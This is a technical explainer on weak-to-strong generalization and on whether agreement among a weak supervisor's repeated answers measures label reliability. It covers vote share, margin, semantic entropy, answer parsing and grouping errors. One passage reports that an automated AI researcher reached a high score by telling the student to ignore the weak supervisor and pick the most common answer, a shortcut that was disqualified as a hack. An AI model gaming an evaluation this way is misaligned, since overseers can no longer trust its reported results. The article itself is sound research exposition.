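# Agreement among a weak supervisor's repeated answers as an estimate of label reliability

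## Weak labels and the idea of asking twice

Language models learn many of their skills from labelled examples, each a question paired with the answer the model should give. When whoever supplies the answers is less capable than the model being trained, researchers call the supplier a weak supervisor, its answers weak labels, and the stronger model the student. A weak supervisor is usually a small language model and sometimes a person. Some of its labels are wrong, and in the cases that matter most, nobody has an answer key to show which.

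An easy way to check a weak supervisor's label is to ask the same question again. If the question has one right answer and the two replies differ, at least one of them is wrong. If ten replies all match, the label seems more reliable. The check is appealing mainly because it needs no answer key. Whether the label is more reliable depends on why the supervisor gave the same answer each time.

### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

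The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They were worried that a future model might write a million lines of complicated code, and that the people training it could not tell whether the code followed their instructions or was safe to run. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so a small model stood in for the human and a large model stood in for the superhuman one. The experiment has three steps.

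1. Fine-tune a small model (that is, train an already trained model further on a narrower task) using true labels. Then let it label a fresh set of examples. These are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could have hoped for.

The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

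$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used Llama2-7B as the weak supervisor. It scored 40.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The student, Mistral-7B, scored 50.9% after training on the supervisor's labels and 59.4% after training on true ones. The weak labels therefore produced 10.5 of a possible 19 points of improvement over the supervisor, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.55. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true labels.

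PGR can also fall below zero, and it is overly sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. On a set of ethics questions, the same supervisor scored 79.0%, a Llama2-13B student scored 67.2% and the ceiling was 84.2%, which gives a PGR of −2.25. Because the gap is only about five points, each point the student loses lowers PGR by nearly 0.2. A dramatic PGR should therefore be read alongside the raw accuracies.

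Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification datasets, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. On the language tasks, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak label, raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

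After that 2023 work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a chat-preference dataset and reached only 0.23, as they report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers on the same pair of small Qwen models, then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method carried over to mathematics (0.94) and partly to coding (0.47), but a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 gave no statistically significant gain. There is now a method that works very well for one pair of small models, but none has been shown to work generally.

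Students are held back partly because they copy their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students matched their supervisor's predictions more often than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if they reproduced some of its mistakes. These mistakes depend on the question rather than occurring at random, so a capable student can learn their pattern. Filtering out the bad labels before training would help, but as *Trust Functions* (2026) points out, the difficulty is identifying which weak labels are correct.

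### One question, ten answers

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Suppose we ask a small model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, so the most common answer has a vote share of 0.7.

The answers differ because a language model does not store a reply and read it out. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, a formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, write the rule compactly: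 divide every score by the temperature $\tau$, then apply the softmax function, so that token $i$ with score $z_i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the model can answer with only two tokens, "Canberra" with a score of 2 and "Sydney" with a score of 1. It answers Canberra 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, although what it has learned about Australia hasn't changed. A vote share therefore means little unless we know the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every draw, so agreement becomes perfect but uninformative.

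In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of false answers to legal questions that depend on location, set the temperature to zero on three commercial models and found that answers still varied, so it asked every question ten times and recorded how often the most frequent answer appeared. Lin (2025) explains in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that the causes include rounding in floating-point arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates. These have little to do with whether the model is unsure. Experimenters also cannot always choose the temperature, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any setting other than the default.

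Another way to ask again is to change the prompt without changing the right answer. Guo and Yang did this with simple rules, shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions and having GPT-4o reword school mathematics problems. Such variants can expose habits that repeating the same prompt would miss. For example, a supervisor that always picks the first option will give the same answer every time until someone reorders the options. Variants also suit human supervisors better, since a person who hears the identical question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it.

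### Why agreement looks like evidence

Someone who picks blindly among four options has about one chance in 262,000 of giving the same answer ten times in a row, while someone who knows the answer gives it every time. Ten matching answers are therefore strong evidence against blind guessing.

The contrast is sharper for open-ended questions because there are many ways to be wrong. An example prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) lists five attempts at 33 × 849: 28,347, 1,490, 27,488, 3,409 and 34,561. No two agree, and all are wrong, since the correct product is 28,017. Wrong answers that change from one sample to the next are scattered errors, and repeated sampling detects them easily.

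The same paper contains an early test of the idea. The researchers hypothesised that a model will repeat an answer it has learned but make up varied answers when it is uncertain. They drew 200 answers per question at temperature 1 and measured how spread out the answers were. On trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's answers were less spread out, on average, when it was right. On programming problems, the signal weakened as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. The researchers concluded that spread was not a robust measure of a model's knowledge. Part of this problem looks fixable, because their measure treated two differently worded correct answers as a disagreement. Later methods group answers by meaning before counting them.

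*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. A more basic problem with the guessing argument is that it supports the second requirement only if wrong answers come from guessing, and many do not. A small model could easily have learned to associate "capital of Australia" more strongly with Sydney, the country's largest city, than with Canberra. It would then answer Sydney ten times out of ten, and this stable error would have a vote share of 1.0, the same as a fact the model has right.

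How often each kind of error occurs has to be measured, but in some domains the most common answer is usually correct. In Anthropic's experiment, one of the automated researchers noticed that this was true of the mathematics problems, so it told the student to choose the most common answer and ignored the weak supervisor. The shortcut worked on those problems, though Anthropic disqualified the entry as a hack.

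### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish reliability, which means that a measurement comes out the same when repeated, from validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is reliable, but every reading is wrong, and repeated weighing will not reveal the error.

Lin treats repeated runs of one prompt as the counterpart of test-retest reliability, in which a person takes the same test again. Rewording the prompt corresponds to parallel-forms reliability, in which the person takes a second test built to be equivalent. Both check stability, and Lin places them before any assessment of validity because an unreliable instrument cannot be valid. Lin also advises suspicion of very high consistency between the items of a questionnaire, since the model may be matching its earlier answers instead of answering each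 item separately.

A test's reliability limits its validity. If the reliability is $r$, the test's correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed $\sqrt{r}$. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose observable validity can be at most about 0.63. Higher reliability raises this limit but does not guarantee any particular level of validity.

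For weak labels, this makes disagreement easier to interpret than agreement. If the supervisor's answers vary widely, any single answer is unreliable, whatever the cause, though the majority answer may still be right, as it was when seven of the ten answers were Canberra. If the answers agree, random variation is no longer the concern, but the supervisor could still be making the same error every time.

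### AUROC and calibration

Researchers check an agreement score by computing it on questions whose answers they do know. They mostly report two things about it. Take five weak labels:

| Label | Vote share | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | yes |
| B | 0.9 | yes |
| C | 0.8 | no |
| D | 0.6 | yes |
| E | 0.5 | no |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three correct and two wrong labels make six pairs. The correct label has the higher score in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, wrong labels tend to score higher than correct ones.

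Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) gives the example that about 70% of answers with a confidence of 70% should be correct. The five vote shares above average 0.76, but only 60% of the labels are right, so the shares are too high as probabilities. With more data, one would sort the labels into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the fraction correct, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

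A score can rank labels well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every vote share in the table preserves the ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the scores become far too low. Giving all five labels a score of 0.6 makes the calibration perfect but lowers the AUROC to 0.5, because the score no longer distinguishes between labels. Ranking matters most for filtering training data, since one keeps the top-ranked labels. Calibration matters for estimating how many errors remain among them.

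Both measures change with the temperature, sometimes by a lot. Lamb and colleagues scored Qwen-2.5-7B by the spread of ten sampled answers to questions about a supplied passage. The AUROC was 0.57 at temperature 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.78 at a tuned temperature. But they tuned it on questions with known answers, which are assumed to be unavailable in the weak-to-strong problem. One could tune on easier questions and hope the temperature also works for hard ones.

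Adding a sixth label to the table, a stable error with a vote share of 1.0, lowers the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.61. No cut-off removes the new label without also removing A, and asking the supervisor another hundred times would not separate them. Stable errors may also matter most to the student. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound under which the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the weak supervisor's bias. The value of asking twice therefore depends on how often a unanimous answer is correct rather than a fixed mistake, which is still an open question.

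## Turning a set of answers into an agreement score

Researchers have to turn a handful of replies into an agreement score before they can measure how often a unanimous answer is correct. The replies are text, and two with the same meaning may share few words. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Draw $N$ replies to the same question.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply and discard the rest.
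3. Decide which answers count as the same, and put those in one group.
4. Count the answers in each group.
5. Compute a score from the counts.

Suppose the ten replies to the question about Australia's capital are "Canberra" (four times), "It's Canberra" (twice), "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (once), "Sydney" (twice) and "Melbourne" (once). A program that compares exact strings finds five different answers, and the most common has four votes. A program that compares meanings finds three answers, with seven, two and one votes.

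### Vote share, margin and entropy

Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the most common answer, $n_2$ the number for the runner-up, and so on. The three usual scores are

$$\text{vote share} = \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{N}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N} \ln \frac{n_j}{N}$$

For the three groups above, the vote share is 0.7 and the margin is 0.5. The entropy, which is zero when all the answers match and rises as the votes spread out, is 0.80. If the same ten replies are instead grouped by exact string, the vote share is 0.4, the margin is 0.2 and the entropy is 1.47. The replies then look much less reliable only because the supervisor varied its wording.

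The three scores can disagree about which label is safest. All the sets of ten answers below have the same vote share:

| Votes | Vote share | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.94 |

The bottom row shows the most agreement by margin and the least by entropy because the two scores treat the three dissenting votes differently. Entropy rises, indicating less agreement, when those votes are scattered across several answers, while the margin shrinks when they are concentrated on one rival. The margin is the better guide if the worry is that the answer the supervisor gave most often might not be its most likely answer.

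*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* makes this precise. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if a model has $m$ possible answers, and its most frequent answer leads the next by a true margin of $\gamma$, then a vote over $N$ independent samples returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

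With three possible answers, this bound guarantees 99% reliability after 43 samples when the margin is 0.5, but only after about 1,060 when it is 0.1. The bound is conservative, so fewer samples will often be enough. It also concerns only the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "margin" differently. Its answer-token margin is the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote, minus that of the most probable other letter. This compares probabilities within one reply instead of votes across many, so computing it requires access to token probabilities.

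### Self-consistency

Voting over samples began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The standard practice was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and so produces one reply. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 replies instead, threw away the reasoning and returned the answer $a$ with the most votes:

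$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The greedy reply subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled replies got 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The hypothesis behind the method is that several correct lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

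On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, but raised that of the smaller UL2-20B only from 4.1% to 7.3%. A weak supervisor may therefore gain fewer points from voting than PaLM-540B did, because the right answer has to appear often enough to win the vote. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the reply, adjusted for the reply's length. PaLM then scored 74.1%, about the same as with plain counting, because it assigned nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong replies.

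The use of agreement as a confidence score started in the same paper. Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of replies that agreed with the final answer, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists later systems that use this signal to send difficult questions to a more expensive model, decide how many samples to draw, or decline to answer.

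Using the vote share as a confidence score requires more than using it to choose an answer. Voting chooses the right answer whenever that answer has the largest share, even if it leads by only 0.3 to 0.2. A confidence score also has to rank labels from different questions by reliability. A method could raise accuracy on every dataset and still rank labels poorly.

### Semantic entropy

Self-consistency works for answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or option letters. Extending it to free text requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed two-way entailment, which treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" meet this condition. "She was born in Lisbon" implies "She was born in Portugal", but the reverse doesn't hold, so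 those two count as different answers.

The full algorithm runs as follows.

1. Sample about ten answers $s$ to the question $x$, and record the probability $p(s \mid x)$ that the model assigned to each.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, using a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Run the classifier in both directions, with the question attached to each answer, because "Paris" alone makes no claim that could imply anything.
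3. If both directions come out as entailment, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group $c$, and compute the entropy over groups:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Comparing each answer with only one member of each group saves time, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier's judgments about which answers match don't always follow this rule, even though sameness of meaning does.

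Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", the entropy would have stayed at 0.94 after grouping.

A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every extra word. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens and rescaled the group probabilities to sum to 1. They also introduced a discrete version for models whose providers hide the token probabilities. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the fraction of sampled answers in the group, so it is the answer entropy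 from earlier, computed after grouping by meaning. The Canberra replies have a discrete semantic entropy of 0.80. Only the discrete version is available when the weak supervisor is a person, because a person has no token probabilities.

The original results were good for their time. Kuhn and colleagues used ten answers per question from OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, and got an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Just counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). The model's ten answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings on trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right.

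Farquhar and colleagues then tested six models on five datasets. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without regard to meaning. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687. The discrete version performed about as well as the full one. The six models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now several generations old.

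The experiment differs from weak labelling in that Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten answers drawn at temperature 1 but judged correctness on an eleventh drawn at temperature 0.1. The score therefore applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. If a weak supervisor's label comes from a separate run like this, someone should check that it falls in the largest group of sampled answers. If nine of the ten samples are Canberra and the label is Sydney, the entropy is low, but the agreement is evidence against the label.

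Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to paragraphs. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and broke them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They scored the claim by averaging the entropy over its questions. If whole biographies were compared instead, two accurate ones could be counted as disagreeing because one began with the subject's family and the other with their career.

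Semantic entropy targets errors that vary from run to run, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations and describe as arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors learned from bad training data. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that semantic entropy did roughly no better than guessing on consistent errors.

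The averages above include such errors because the researchers scored every wrong answer, not just the arbitrary ones. An AUROC near 0.8 therefore suggests that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the mistakes on those datasets, but we can't infer from it what proportion of a particular weak supervisor's mistakes are arbitrary.

### Extraction errors

Every score depends on a parser, the program that finds the final answer in a reply. Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". *ABCD* (2026) describes a longer series of rules for multiple-choice questions. The parser looks for "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for the text of any option. If it finds none of these, it uses the last sentence. Each rule takes the last match, so a reply that ends by ruling out an option could count as a vote for it.

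Parsers fail more often on some models than on others, and small models can be very bad at following a required format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, pattern-matching rules found no answer in 36.4% of replies from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, 25.2% from the 8-billion version and 7.4% from the 70-billion version. For EuroLLM-1.7B, the failure rate on much easier science questions was 97.6%. Size isn't the whole explanation, since parsing failed more often on the larger of two Apertus models on GPQA (21.2% against 4.9%). But weak supervisors are usually small, so anyone using these scores should measure the failure rate first.

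*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of its answer parser. Of the 500 replies checked, the parser had extracted an answer from 98.7%. Of the replies it failed on, 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were degenerate output such as endless repetition of one character.

There is no standard way to handle an unreadable reply. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them, Ding counts them as incorrect, and *ABCD* assigns a random option. Suppose ten replies to a four-option question contain five votes for A, two for B and three unreadable outputs. Excluding the unreadable outputs gives A a vote share of 5/7, or 0.71. Keeping them in the total gives 0.5, and replacing them with random letters gives about 0.58 on average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, only 63 of 12,672 samples had no extracted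 answer, so the choice hardly mattered. At Llama-3 1B's failure rate, it could affect which labels pass a filter. The worst choice is to give all unreadable replies the same label and count it in the vote, because ten failures would then look like perfect agreement.

A parser can also misread every reply in the same way. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available parser for multilingual mathematics problems. The parser treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, but German writers use the full stop to separate thousands. A German reply of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1. If all ten replies correctly gave one thousand in that format, the pipeline would report the wrong answer, 1, with a vote share of 1.0.

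### Grouping errors

Grouping is trivial for multiple-choice questions, where semantic entropy reduces to grouping answers by the extracted letter (*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, 2026). With free text, a grouping program can split answers that mean the same thing, which makes the label look less reliable than it is, or merge answers that conflict, which makes it look more reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of splitting. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so two-way entailment put the answers in separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The two answers agree for most purposes, so two-way entailment was stricter than necessary for this question. How strict the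 test should be depends on what the label is for.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping against 300 hand-labelled examples and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports less reassuring results from testing the usual comparison tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, had the opposite problem, giving a similarity of 0.91 even when the researchers changed the key fact in a correct answer and nothing else.

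Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder specifically to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and used another model to mark them right or wrong. During training, the encoder learned to place two correct answers to the same question close together and a wrong one further away. They added the encoder to existing methods and changed nothing else. Across 18 combinations of models and datasets, some of them involving images, the mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577, not much better than guessing, to 0.840.

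This is strong evidence that grouping matters, though it probably overstates the weakness of the 2024 method. The baseline grouped answers with an entailment classifier, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had chosen GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters. The new encoder also has to be trained on questions with known answers. Those can come from another dataset, as they did here, so the method doesn't require an answer key for the weak labels themselves.

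Other refinements change how the answers contribute to the score. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces entailment with distances between encoded answers, which risks merging contradictory answers if the encoder is general-purpose. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups, which suits vague replies. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes another method that turns the groups into multiple-choice options and uses the probability the model gives each one.

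Kernel Language Entropy uses graded similarities between every pair of answers instead of sorting the answers into groups. In experiments by Hoche and colleagues with the standard entailment classifier, its better version had a mean AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy. With the new encoder, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.756 and 0.726. Much of Kernel Language Entropy's advantage seems to have come from being less affected by bad comparisons between answers.

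### Ties and small samples

When two answers tie for first place, the pipeline needs a rule for choosing the label. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Ding's data, which has 50 samples per question. The vote was tied in 0.8% of runs on GPQA and 7.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, 4% to 6% of votes were tied, and the correct answer was among the tied options in well over half of these ties.

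Simple tie-breaking rules can bias the chosen answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the lowest answer, which favours small numbers on AIME, though switching to a random choice barely changed their results. In one set of 1,837 votes from *Selecting or Solving?*, 49 were tied, and choosing alphabetically instead of by first appearance would have changed the answer in 26 of them. An alphabetical rule is a poor choice for weak labels because it adds extra A's to the training data, and a student could learn that pattern. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) offers three alternatives: record that there was no consensus, draw more samples until the tie breaks, or choose at random among the leaders. Recording no consensus is a natural choice for filtering labels, since a tied vote has a margin of zero.

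Small samples also bias entropy downwards, because they miss rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The clue is the number of answers that appear exactly once, $f_1$. If many answers are one-offs, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The estimated chance that the next answer will be one already seen is $\hat C = 1 - f_1/N$, and an existing formula uses it to correct the entropy:

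$$\hat H = -\sum_j \frac{\hat C p_j \ln(\hat C p_j)}{1 - (1 - \hat C p_j)^N}, \qquad p_j = \frac{n_j}{N}$$

Among the Canberra replies, only Melbourne appears once, so $\hat C$ is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00. The Miller–Madow correction, used in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, is simpler. It adds $(K-1)/(2N)$, where $K$ is the number of observed groups, which gives 0.90.

McCabe and colleagues improved the ecologists' estimate by combining it with one based on how similar the answers are. They used semantic entropy computed from 100 samples with token probabilities as the reference value. Their estimate from ten samples came closer to this value than the uncorrected score did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80.

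The ecologists' correction has no effect on a unanimous set. If all ten answers match, no answer appears only once, so $\hat C$ is 1 and the corrected entropy is still zero. Yet a supervisor that gives a different answer 10% of the time will produce ten matching answers in about 35% of sets. The correction helps to separate doubtful labels from very doubtful ones, but a filter mostly has to choose among the labels with the highest agreement.

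### The number of options

A vote share means little without the number of possible answers. Ding makes this point about GPQA and AIME: with four options, even random answers produce a vote share of at least a quarter, while on AIME the floor is far lower. The effect is easy to calculate for a supervisor that guesses blindly ten times:

| Possible answers | Lowest possible vote share | Average vote share | Chance of 0.5 or more |
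|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | certain |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 | about 1 in 4 billion |

A vote share of 0.5 is the least agreement possible on a yes-or-no question, but on a question with a thousand possible answers it almost rules out blind guessing. The supervisor could still be repeating a mistake it is prone to.

Entropy has the same problem in reverse, because its maximum grows with the number of options. With ten samples, it cannot exceed 0.69 for two options but can reach 2.30 when all ten answers differ. Dividing by the maximum puts the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, but they still aren't equally informative, because real supervisors do not guess evenly. A supervisor that prefers the first option will show more agreement than the blind-guessing average even if it knows nothing about the question. A single cut-off for a mixed dataset would therefore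 tend to keep too many yes-or-no labels and discard too many open-ended ones. It is safer to rank labels only against others with the same answer format.

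## What agreement measures as samples accumulate

Ten identical answers can come from a supervisor that has learned the correct answer or from one that repeats a mistake, and a thousand samples may not distinguish the two. In a simple model of what the extra samples add, the supervisor has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and every sample is an independent draw. For the question about Australia's capital, the probabilities might be 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne.

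### Convergence to the leading answer

By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as samples accumulate. The vote share therefore approaches the largest of the probabilities:

$$\text{vote share} \to \max_a p(a)$$

The correct answer does not appear in this formula. If the supervisor had a 0.7 chance of saying Sydney and a 0.2 chance of saying Canberra, the vote share would still approach 0.7. More samples give a more precise measurement of how concentrated the supervisor's answers are, whatever those answers are.

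Small samples also overstate how concentrated the supervisor's answers are, as Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* The winning answer is whichever came up most often in the sample, so chance tends to inflate its share. If the supervisor gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the winner's share converges to 0.40 but averages about 0.46 with ten samples. Khanbayov and Kurban point to an unbiased alternative, the fraction of pairs of answers that match. It estimates a different quantity, the chance that two random answers agree, which is 0.28 for this question.

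The assumptions of fixed probabilities and independent draws fit the available data fairly well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five separate sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. For runs in which a wrong answer won the vote, Zhang and colleagues simulated independent draws from the preferences the model had shown on the same question in other runs. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the real agreement for five open models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from a less controlled collection, so the shortfall may reflect the way the data were gathered rather than the model's behaviour.

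### The jury theorem for one question

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority voting in 1785, with jurors in mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. With an odd number of votes $N$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

| Votes | Majority right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority right if $p = 0.4$ |
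|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column mirrors the middle one, which people usually quote, and applies whenever the supervisor leans towards the wrong answer. A single sample from such a supervisor still has a 40% chance of being right by luck. Voting averages out that luck, so the majority answer becomes more likely to be wrong as samples accumulate. This happens often on difficult material. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that voting lowered accuracy on more than half of the GPQA questions for two small models, although it slightly raised their overall scores.

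With more than two possible answers, voting can converge on the correct answer even if the supervisor gives it less than half the time, as long as it is the most likely answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each. One sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over ten samples is right about 62% of the time (breaking ties at random), and the accuracy approaches 100% as samples accumulate. Voting therefore corrects the labels on many questions that the supervisor usually gets wrong, provided its wrong answers are spread across several alternatives.

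Both effects appear in the Llama-3.2-1B data. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 samples, and the remaining samples, up to 256, added little. Bay and Yearick call this plateau the modal ceiling because it equals the fraction of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong. The right answer appeared at least once in the 256 attempts on 88% of the problems, but voting produced a wrong answer on nearly half of these.

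### A worked example with 1,000 questions

A filter has to deal with many questions at once, and they will not all be alike. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 questions of three types:

- On 600 easy questions, it gives the right answer 90% of the time and one wrong answer the other 10%.
- On 150 misleading questions, it gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10%.
- On 250 hard questions, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20%.

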